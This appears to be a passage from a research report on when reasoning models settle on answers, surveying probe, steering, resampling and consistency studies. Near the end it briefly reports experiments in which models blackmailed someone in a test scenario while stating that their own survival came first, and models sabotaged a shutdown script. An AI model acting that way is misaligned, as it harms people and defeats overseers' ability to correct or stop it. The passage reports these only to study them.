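If a model settles on an answer as soon as it reads the question, its reasoning mostly puts into words something it already believed, which fits the prior-disposition view. If it settles only after pages of reasoning, the run itself produced the belief, which fits the end-of-chain view. In 2026 several groups tried to find when models settle by reading their activations, cutting their reasoning short, or rerunning them from the middle of a chain of thought.

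### What the prompt can settle

Experiments that examine only the prompt are limited in how accurately they can predict a run's answer. All 100 runs of the invented example share the same activations at that point, so a probe makes the same prediction for all of them. It is right in 70 runs if it predicts A and 30 if it predicts B, so no probe can exceed 70% accuracy. The activations before reasoning can encode the 70 to 30 odds, but not which runs will end in B.

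Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random run that ended in A than to a random run that ended in B, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The limit applies to AUROC too. Suppose every question in a test splits 70/30, with A the more common answer on half the questions and B on the other half. The best a probe can do is give a high score to every run on the first half and a low score to every run on the second. A run that ended in A then has a high score 70% of the time, and a run that ended in B has a low score 70% of the time. The A run scores higher in 49% of pairs and the two tie in 42%, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21, or 0.70.

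When a probe scores 0.95 before the model starts reasoning, the model's answers can't vary much between runs on most of the test questions. A high score therefore depends partly on which questions the experimenters chose.

There is good evidence that a model's activations partly encode its odds of solving a problem before it starts to answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict how often a model would solve a problem over repeated runs. They used about 4,000 competition problems for secondary school students, and ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, five times on each problem and some smaller models 50 times. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe ranks the problems exactly by their difficulty for the model and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to that difficulty.

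For two small mathematics models the correlation was 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.58 when the model reasoned briefly, 0.50 at the medium setting and 0.40 at the longest. A simple predictor that used only the words of the problem reached 0.42, 0.31 and 0.25 at the same settings, so the activations contained information about the chance of success that the wording alone did not. But the longer the model reasoned, the less well its starting state predicted the result. This may be because more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the run, or because longer reasoning solved more problems, which leaves fewer differences in success rate to rank. Each success rate was also estimated from only five runs, and the noise in those estimates lowers all of these correlations.

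Activations seem to contain even less advance information about a model's reasoning steps than about its answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used activations during a chain of thought to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead, and accuracy fell with distance. It also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from activations at its start, but the predictions were unreliable on tasks with no fixed solution procedure, such as commonsense questions. A model can therefore start out likely to reach a certain answer without having a detailed plan for getting there.

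### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

On some tasks, one answer is so likely from the start that the model's activations before it reasons are nearly enough to predict the answer. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of user requests with a list of software tools, and recorded whether the model called a tool. A probe that read the activations just before the first token of reasoning predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets. The probe did noticeably worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, but was almost perfect by the end. Its predictions before the reasoning and at the end matched more than 80% of the time.

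The researchers then tested whether the early signal influences the choice. They averaged the activations that came before a tool call, subtracted the average of those that came before no call, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as it worked:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here h is the original activation, μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Researchers call this steering. At the strongest settings, steering changed between 11% and 79% of choices, depending on the model, the set of requests and the direction of the push. A push of similar size derived from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

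In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song but the only tool was the volume control, so it should set the volume to 100.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice before they begin to deliberate in text. That seems right for these tasks, but the steering is weaker evidence than it looks. They steered the model while it read the prompt and at every later token, so the steering could have changed the reasoning step by step. Changing only the state at the end of the prompt would be a cleaner test of the prior-disposition view. The prompt also largely decides the choice, which depends on whether the tools fit the request.

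Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, compared tasks where reasoning matters more with tasks where it matters less. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, none trained as reasoning models, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the probe read the last token before the reasoning began. The table averages the results over the five models.

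| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 69% | 78% | 0.748 |

The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance on tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where the models had to work out the answer. We would expect this pattern if the models recall or recognise some answers and compute others.

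Another of their tests bears on how firmly a model holds an early answer. They took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer no more than 20% of the time. They then replaced the reasoning with a lightly altered version that pointed to the wrong answer. On the anachronism questions, where the models hardly needed reasoning, they changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time. So a model can have an answer ready and still abandon it when the reasoning it is given supports a different one. A person who trusted her written notes over her first impression would do the same, so the early answer may still have been a belief.

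Steering worked on these models too, and it changed answers more often than an equally large push in a random direction. Sometimes the steered model invented a fact to fit its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues steered the models at every token, including those that stated the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have partly influenced the choice of those tokens directly.

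When they repeated the experiments on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, the results were much weaker. The AUROC was considerably lower on every task except the anachronisms, where it was still above 0.9. Steering changed the answer barely more often than a random push did, even on the anachronisms. A state that predicts the answer without influencing it fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, so this is evidence against calling it the model's belief. The evidence isn't strong, because the steering method may not suit that model, and Esakkiraja and colleagues did change the choices of two other reasoning models.

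*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a clearer contrast between answering at once and reasoning first, on a task where the model decides whether to intervene or hold back. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a text-only predictor. A probe after the reasoning reached 0.976. With reasoning switched off, a probe at the same prompt position as the first probe reached 0.997.

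That last figure is less surprising than it seems, since a model that must answer immediately has to have the answer ready by the end of the prompt. But it raises a problem for using forced answers to find out what a reasoning model believed beforehand, because telling the model to answer at once seems to produce a state that isn't there when the model is about to reason. Audi suspected that people often form a belief on the spot when someone asks, and here a measurement supports a similar suspicion about a model. In the invented example, the 55 forced answers for B may show only what the model answers when it can't reason first.

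*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a much smaller study, examines runs in which a model departs from its usual answer. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash the car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and made no clear recommendation in the other 6. Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning switched on.

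Jo then used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read the state just before each recommendation. Its answer was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that recommended walking and 5 of 6 that recommended driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. Jo interprets this to mean that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. This would match how the prior-disposition view explains a run that ends against the model's lean.

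Six runs on one question are weak evidence, though. The reader was also very sensitive to wording. When Jo asked it an open question about the coming answer, the reader identified "walk" in only 2 of 16 runs, even after the model had started to write its recommendation, compared with 11 of 16 when the question named both options. And if the state still indicated "walk" just before the model wrote "drive", it is unclear whether the state had much to do with the model's conclusion.

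### Following the answer through a run

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's answer from an unfinished chain of thought, to see when the answer settles. They trained probes on the activations so far, forced the model to answer at that point, and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and name the answer the reasoning had committed to, if any. If the probe can predict the answer long before Gemini can, the reasoning model is writing as though the question were open when its activations already indicate the answer. The paper calls such reasoning performative.

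The researchers tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice exams. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that take several steps to solve. Probes that read a single token did no better than chance, so they used a probe that pools the activations of all the text so far and learns how to weight the tokens.

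Their performativity score compares how fast the two kinds of prediction improve. If the reader's accuracy climbs steadily from 25% to 95% over the chain while the probe's climbs from 75% to 95%, the reader gains 0.7 and the probe 0.2, so the score is about 0.5. A score near 0 means that both improve at about the same rate, as they should if the model reaches its answer through the written reasoning.

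| Model and exam | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, both models' answers were often predictable from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, predictions from R1's activations began near chance and improved as the text went on. This sharp contrast suggests that R1 starts with a belief about the answer on recall questions but forms one during the run on hard questions. GPT-OSS shows the same pattern more weakly.

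Whether a question can be answered by recall depends partly on the model. When Boppana and colleagues ran smaller versions of R1 on MMLU, the answer became predictable later in the reasoning. With the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A small model may have to work out a fact that a large model has stored, so the right account of belief could differ between two models that give the same answer.

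Even on MMLU, only 215 of 522 responses settled early by a strict standard, which required R1's probe to be at least 90% confident in its answer from the first step and never fall below that. In the other 307 responses (59%), the probe's confidence was below 90% at some point. Signs of second thoughts, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, occurred about 4.5 times per 100 steps in those responses and 2 times per 100 in the confident ones, so the visible hesitation partly reflected real uncertainty.

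In one example, R1 had to say what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's confidence in the option that would be right in Python 2 reached 90% after R1 had gone through the choices. At step 38, R1 considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A researcher who had stopped the chain at step 37 would have concluded that the model firmly held a belief it dropped at the next step.

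The order of events was less regular elsewhere. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in its text shortly after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. GPT-OSS tended to reconsider in its text before the jump. The pattern changed with the size of the time window or the threshold for a jump, and the researchers draw no general conclusion about which comes first.

The main weakness for this report is that Boppana and colleagues had roughly one response per question in their test set. When the probe is confident from the first step, the run may have settled, or nearly every run on that question may end the same way, and only repeated runs could distinguish these cases. Their score also compares rates of improvement and ignores the size of the gap between the probe and the reader, so a probe that stayed exactly 20 points ahead throughout would score 0.

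In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model settles on its answer gradually or suddenly. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and forced the model to answer. Sentence i raises the model's confidence by Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, where pᵢ is its confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise.

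The experiments covered GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition mathematics, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. In 3,119 responses by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually had a much larger effect than any other. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS. After the boundary, the forced answer hardly changed, although the model often went on to question and recheck it.

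These figures describe only some responses, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every one in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They also required the reasoning to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. This filter suits a study of what reasoning adds, but it removes the cases that would support a prior state. It also removes most runs that end in a wrong answer, so if A were correct on the invented question, the study would include few or none of the 30 runs that went to B. The experiments can therefore show that an answer formed in the run usually forms abruptly, but not how often answers form in the run.

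The filter may also explain why two findings disagree. Scalena and colleagues found that the boundary's position depends mainly on the model family, while Boppana and colleagues found that early settling depends on the question's difficulty. Removing the easy questions leaves less variation in difficulty to affect the results.

To test whether the sentences before the boundary affect the answer more than those after it, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on one of the mathematics sets. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the model saw only the altered text in the first condition but still had all the original reasoning up to the boundary in the second. The researchers call the later text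 epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on the answer, but altering half of its numbers changed the answer 28% of the time.

Runs on the same problem also tended to consider the same temporary answers. Many responses reached a confident wrong answer before the final one, and these were more than twice as long as those that reached the final answer directly. For pairs of GPT-OSS-20B runs on the same mathematics problem, the researchers divided the number of temporary answers both runs considered by the number that at least one run considered. The median was 0.71. The candidates a run considers seem to come mostly from the weights and the question, which all runs share, though this was measured on problems where both runs ended well.

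### Rerunning from the middle

Forcing an answer shows what the model would say if it stopped, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it continued. Macar and colleagues measure where continued runs end by resampling from a chosen sentence. The share of continuations from step k that end in A is an estimate of p_k(A), the run's chance of ending in A.

This probability obeys a rule that forced answers do not. At any step, the chance that the run will end in A is the average of the chances after each possible next step, weighted by how likely that step is:

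E[p_{k+1}(A) | the first k steps] = p_k(A)

So the average of p_k(A) over many runs stays at 0.7, even as individual runs spread out towards 0 and 1. Forced answers can drift, as in the invented example, where A goes from 45% without reasoning to 70% with it.

The rule also gives a way to measure how much of a split one step settles. In the earlier economics example, a run starts with a 70% chance of ending in A, so the variance of the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The decision about the constraint raises that chance to 90% three times out of four and lowers it to 10% otherwise. The variance between those two groups is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6², or 0.12, so the decision settles 0.12/0.21, or about 57%, of the variation. If the figure were close to 100%, the run would in effect form its belief at that decision. If every step settled 1% or 2%, the model would not have made up its mind at any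 single step.

The experiment with hinted exam questions fits the second pattern, and Macar and colleagues describe the hints' influence as smooth and cumulative. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) found that trained probes can predict, before any reasoning, whether a model will end up arguing for a hinted answer. The two findings are compatible if the hint raises the odds of the hinted answer from the start of every run and the reasoning then gradually turns those odds into an answer.

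Macar and colleagues found that the answer also settled gradually when Qwen3-8B read a CV and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. They chose eight prompts on which the answer varied, with an average of 46% in favour, generated 500 chains of thought for each and resampled once from every sentence. They defined the effect of a kind of sentence as the average change in the chance of a yes after the model writes it. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified lowered the chance, and sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often did too. Similar sentences had similar effects in different chains. Each run reached its decision by combining a different selection of considerations, which the model weighs in much the same way every time.

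This result supports both the end-of-chain view and the distribution view. The weights seem to fix which considerations count and which answer each one favors, and this looks like a standing tendency. Sampling determines which considerations come up in a given run, and there is no decision until some of them have. But the researchers picked prompts with divided answers, so the study does not show how common such cases are.

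Mathematics problems and hiring decisions may settle differently because a calculation often has one line after which the answer is obvious, and a judgement about a candidate does not. The measurements also differ, because a forced answer can change abruptly at the sentence that first states a result, even if full reruns from just before that sentence would nearly always have reached the same result.

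Macar and colleagues also give a reason for caution about experiments that edit a chain by hand. They tested four reasoning models in a scenario where an AI agent could blackmail someone, and tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other chains changed the rate of blackmail very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The models often ignored or overwrote text that didn't fit its context. Scalena and colleagues' altered numbers and Cox and colleagues' altered reasoning are also text that the model didn't produce itself, so those experiments may understate how much a model relies on its own reasoning.

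The same experiments show that a sentence can appear in a chain of thought while having little effect on the conclusion. Statements that the agent's own survival came first were easy to remove by resampling, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. A confident statement in a run's reasoning therefore doesn't always show what the run believes.

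### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

The studies so far follow a single answer to a single question. But a belief should explain many different responses, and Smolin and Wilder test most directly whether one number explains them. They asked the model 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as a range or in words, and the other 13 asked for a decision. The model reasoned before answering each question, in a separate run at temperature 1.

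Twelve of the decisions were the matched thresholds, error costs and bets described earlier. If missing the event is r times as bad as a false alarm, the equivalent probability threshold is 1/(r + 1). The researchers used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They assumed that every response depends on the model's hidden degree of belief about the case, z, and otherwise varies independently. For a yes-or-no decision j, the assumption is:

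logit Pr(yes) = α_j + β_j × logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log(z/(1 − z)). The slope β_j is always positive, so a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the logit of z equals −α_j/β_j. For example, if that happens at z = 1/3 and β_j is 4, the model says yes about 17% of the time when z is 0.25 and about 88% of the time when z is 0.45. A larger slope would make the switch from no to yes sharper. The model's numerical probability reports are assumed to scatter around z itself, which ties this hidden number to the ordinary probability scale.

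These restrictions matter because with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour. Here, changing z can only make each response more or less likely in a consistent direction. Smolin and Wilder fitted the α's and β's on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports, so the responses they predicted were never used to estimate the belief.

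For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the cases well and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Scores rose broadly with general ability across the nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In weak models, a higher z made a yes only slightly more likely.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of posing a decision and predicted behaviour on the third. They also fitted it to two subjects, such as kidney disease and the game of Werewolf, and predicted behaviour on the remaining one. With the strongest models, AUROCs stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Accuracy dropped considerably with weaker models.

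For the best models, a single request for a probability also recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other responses. An evaluator can therefore start by asking such a model how likely it thinks something is.

They also tested whether the hidden number, z, leaves out anything the model knows about whether the patient is ill. If z captures all of it, then once you know z, the model's decision should tell you nothing more about whether the patient is ill. For capable models, the decision added very little information beyond z.

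These results are the strongest evidence in this literature that the word "belief" refers to something stable. The 16 responses came from separate runs with separate chains of thought, so whatever z tracks must be common to the runs. That counts against a strict end-of-chain view, on which each run's belief is unrelated to the others'. It also counts against the no-settled-belief view as a general account of strong models, at least for judgements like these.

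But the test is weaker evidence about split answers than the high scores suggest. The predictions have to distinguish between cases, which can differ a great deal. Any competent model will rate kidney disease as more likely in a 70-year-old with diabetes than in a healthy 25-year-old, on every run and however the question is put. The scores could therefore be high even if the runs disagreed about what to do for a patient whose risk is between those two. Each problem was also a single decision about a yes-or-no fact. Llama 3.1 70B's results for Werewolf cover only the 63% of cases in which all 16 of its responses were readable.

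### Five chains of thought, five answers from each

The branching test directly measures differences between runs on the same case by having a model state a probability five times after each of five chains of thought. Smolin and Wilder ran it on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 with 30 cases from each of the three domains, for a total of 750 probabilities per model and domain. They did not ask for a number in the chains, so that a chain could inform the probability without fixing it.

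The design divides the variation within a case into two parts. Some of it is variation between the averages of the five chains, and the rest is variation among the five answers that follow the same chain. The share due to the chains is:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) would be 0 if it didn't matter which chain the model had written, and 1 if the chain completely determined the probability. The values were typically around 0.5. For example, if a model's probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of six percentage points, an ICC of 0.5 would mean that the chain averages and the answers within a chain each had a standard deviation of a little over four points.

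If the belief were complete before reasoning and the reasoning only expressed it, the chain shouldn't matter and the ICC should be near 0. If the first chain fully settled the belief, the ICC should be near 1, apart from some noise in turning a belief into a number. The result is in between, which fits the idea that every run starts from a shared credence and then revises it. The half of the variation that remains within a chain need not be noise. The model was again told to reason before giving a probability, and some of the variation may come from this second round of reasoning moving the belief further.

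The ICC shows how the variation is divided, but not how far apart the runs are. A model whose probabilities for a patient ranged from 10% to 12% could have the same ICC as one whose probabilities ranged from 10% to 80%. The first would have one belief for nearly every practical purpose, while the second would have a different belief in each run.

Smolin and Wilder extended the test from stated probabilities to behaviour. They generated 20 chains per case and collected 16 responses after each. Responses that followed the same chain generally predicted one another better than responses that followed different chains, and sometimes much better. What a run concludes therefore affects what it does next. A saved conversation ending in B would have to show the same effect before anyone called B its belief.

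This turns part of the dispute over who holds the belief into a question of degree. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish what an instance believes from what the model believes. On their evidence, the weights supply a belief that works well for comparing cases and predicting runs that haven't started, and the chain of thought adds a part that belongs to the individual run.

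The size of the second part in the best models is unknown. The branching test left out GPT-5.6 Terra and the other models at the top of the range, which were the models most predictable from a single number. Longer reasoning might make the chain matter more, as the falling correlations for GPT-OSS-20B suggest, or it might lead different chains to the same conclusion more often. Repeating the test with a strong reasoning model at several reasoning lengths, on questions with known splits, would show which of these happens.

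## When disagreement between runs is an inconsistency

An evaluator who reads one run ending in A and another ending in B may well report that the model contradicts itself. Whether that is fair depends on what the model believed, so the answer differs across the four views.

| View | Verdict on an A-run and a B-run | What would be an inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-chain | Two believers disagree | One run concludes both A and B |
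| Distribution | Both runs are draws from one credence | Credences on linked questions break the rules of probability |
| Prior-disposition | The model leans towards B, and the A-run failed to express it | The lean reverses when the same question comes in other words |
| No-settled-belief | The model has no belief on the question that could be inconsistent | Settled beliefs on other questions conflict |

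The end-of-chain verdict requires treating each run as a separate believer, because a single believer that held both A and B would be inconsistent. The prior-disposition verdict fits better when reasoning only occasionally leads the model away from its initial lean than it does in this example, where that happened in 70 of the 100 runs.

### What a count of contradictions measures

Researchers often measure inconsistency by asking a model the same question several times and counting how often two answers conflict. In the invented example, 2,100 (70 × 30) of the 4,950 possible pairs of runs contain one A and one B, which is 42%. In general, if a model gives one of two answers with probability s, two independent runs disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). This is 0.42 when s is 0.7, 0.5 when the answers split evenly, and 0.095 when s is 0.95.

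That formula depends only on the share s, so the evaluator can learn only how split the answers are from the count. On the distribution view, two runs of a model with a coherent credence of 0.7 in A will contradict each other 42% of the time by chance alone. Ten runs on the 70/30 question will contain at least one contradiction 97% of the time.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a coherent model may give conflicting answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the answers. They argue that contradictions can still show incoherence if the evaluator chooses the questions carefully. In one experiment, models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority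 over finishing the task. In another experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and when researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it every time.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each one to a model 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers if no single agent could sincerely stand behind both. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ measures the spread, and e^H can be read as the effective number of positions the model holds. This is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. For the invented example it would be 1.84.

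Current models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data, such as insecure code, multiplied the number of positions by roughly 1.1 to 2.3. When asked who it was, GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 runs, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

This method rules out ambiguity and makes indifference unlikely, but it doesn't rule out uncertainty. Graham and colleagues could reply that the model was free to say it was unsure, and that saying so every time would count as a single position. That reply is fair for "Who are you?", where a model has little to be unsure about. But on a hard economics problem, a model may honestly find the argument for A in one run and the argument for B in another, and state its conclusion without hedging each time. Contradictions are good evidence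 of incoherence only where a coherent model would nearly always give the same answer.

### Asking for p and for not-p

The distribution view leads to a test that works on uncertain questions too. Take a claim p, such as "the constraint binds", and its denial, not-p. The evaluator asks a model many times whether p is true and, in separate runs, equally often whether not-p is true. Let a be the share of runs that say yes to p and b the share that say yes to not-p. If these shares are credences, they must add up to 1.

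Two runs contradict each other if both say yes or both say no, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

| Yes to p | Yes to not-p | Sum | Pairs of runs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 82% |

If a model affirms a claim in 70% of runs and its denial in 30%, the rates are coherent because they add up to 100%, even though 42% of the pairs of answers contradict each other. Rates of 90% and 90% are incoherent, because nobody can be 90% sure of both a claim and its denial. Counting contradictions can rank models in the wrong order, since the incoherent rates of 90% and 30% produce fewer contradictions than the coherent rates of 70% and 30%.

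The same thing happens when a model states probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give an example in which a model gives a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance, both for a claim and for its opposite. Both probabilities average 0.5, so the averages add up to 1, but the sum of a single pair differs from 1 by 0.3 on average.

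The less incoherent a model is, the more runs the test needs to detect it. With n runs of each question, the standard error of the sum a + b is √((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))/n), which is about 0.20 for true rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and ten runs of each. If the evaluator calls a model incoherent when it says yes at least 14 times out of 20, she will wrongly flag the model with rates of 0.7 and 0.3 about 4% of the time and almost never miss the one with rates of 0.9 and 0.9. If she accepts one false alarm in 20 experiments and wants to detect a real violation in four out of five, she needs roughly 3.3/d² runs of each question, where d is the sum's distance from 1. That is about 80 runs when d is 0.2 and 330 when it is 0.1.

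Averaging the size of the violation over many questions doesn't remove this problem, because the size is always positive, so random deviations above and below 1 don't cancel. With ten runs of each question, a perfectly coherent model with rates of 0.7 and 0.3 would show an average violation of about 0.16. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* when they measured whether models change their stated probabilities once money or other stakes are involved. They first calculated how much change sampling alone would produce, which they call a noise floor, and then how far the measured change exceeded it.

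A model can pass the test without having credences, since slips alone could produce rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and tossing a coin for every answer would give 0.5 and 0.5. Failure is more informative, but as Matta and colleagues point out, it could mean either that the model's credences are incoherent or that its answer frequencies don't reflect them. For example, a model might have sensible credences and a habit of saying yes. Either way, the frequencies aren't coherent credences, which is enough to refute the distribution view for that question.

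### Models that say no to both

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran a version of this test on 4,834 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question asked whether X was larger, later or further south than Y, and the other swapped X and Y. They removed ambiguous pairs and pairs where giving both questions the same answer would not be a contradiction. They then asked 15 models from six developers each question ten times at temperature 0.7, with instructions to reason before answering yes or no.

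They flagged a pair if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This is equivalent to the p and not-p test. Suppose p is true, and the model says yes to p at rate a and yes to the swapped question at rate b. Its accuracy is then a on the first question and 1 − b on the second. The difference is a − (1 − b), or a + b − 1, which is how far the two yes rates are from adding up to 1. A model with yes rates of 0.7 and 0.3 is right 70% of the time on both questions, so the difference is zero even though its runs contradict each other.

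They also required that the model lean towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and that this lean favour the wrong answer on the less accurate question in the pair. By these criteria, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 6.5%. Reasoning models failed much less often. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 0.37% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed a small amount of reasoning, on two.

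Some flagged pairs were probably due to luck, since a coherent model with rates of 0.7 and 0.3 would show a 50-point difference in about 3% of experiments that ran each question ten times. To check this, Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates of flagged pairs, and 76% of those pairs still met the standard.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the example they print, it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. One of the two places must be south of the other, but the yes rates add up to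 at most 0.38, so they can't be credences in the two claims.

On the end-of-chain view, none of these runs need be inconsistent, because each reaches a conclusion and gives a reason for it. The fault is in how the model reasons, since it applies a standard to one question and drops it for the other. The prior-disposition view has some support here, because probes found part of the lean in the activations before the reasoning began. But the model leaned towards a word across a whole type of question, which is not a belief about where a river is.

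Another explanation is that swapping the names changes which facts the model recalls. In about half of the flagged pairs (the median across models), the model changed only its facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates. In 18% (also the median), it kept the same facts but argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain.

Newer models can still give incoherent probabilities when they answer without reasoning. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off on 480 pairs of questions, one asking whether a label applied to a text and the other whether it did not. They measured the probability that the model's first token was "yes". The two probabilities in a pair should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.29 on average, and in 196 pairs the model favoured "no" to both questions. When they told the model to state a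 probability instead, the average error was 0.12, and the sums tended to be too high rather than too low. They also tested Jev, a commercial model whose only output is a probability. Its error was 0.06, about five times what the variation between its repeated answers would produce.

### Consistent runs and inconsistent majorities

Suppose every run answers yes or no to each of a set of linked claims and never contradicts itself. The share of runs that say yes to each claim must then obey the axioms of probability. Let f(s) be the share that say yes to a claim s, which lies between 0 and 1. Every run says yes to a claim that has to be true, so its share is 1. If s and t can't both be true, no run says yes to both, and a run says yes to "s or t" exactly when it says yes to one of them. So f(s or t) = f(s) + f(t). These are all the axioms a finite set of claims needs, and they imply that the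 shares for s and not-s add up to 1.

This result weakens the argument that coherent frequencies support the distribution view. If 70 runs believe A, 30 believe B and each is consistent, the frequencies are coherent even though no run has any doubt. So coherent frequencies can't show whether a model has a single credence of 0.7 in A or produces runs with conflicting beliefs. If the frequencies are incoherent, either some runs contradict themselves or the wording of a question has changed which kinds of run the model produces. The second explanation fits the river example, where a separate run answered each question.

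The most common answers can still contradict each other. Suppose a model must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant broke its terms", so that the defendant is liable exactly when both are true. Suppose also that three kinds of run are equally common. In the first, the model accepts both p and q and finds the defendant liable. In the second it accepts only p, and in the third only q, so in both it finds the defendant not liable. The model therefore accepts p in two thirds of runs and q in two thirds of runs, but also finds the defendant not liable in two thirds of runs, which contradicts p and q together.

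| Run | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
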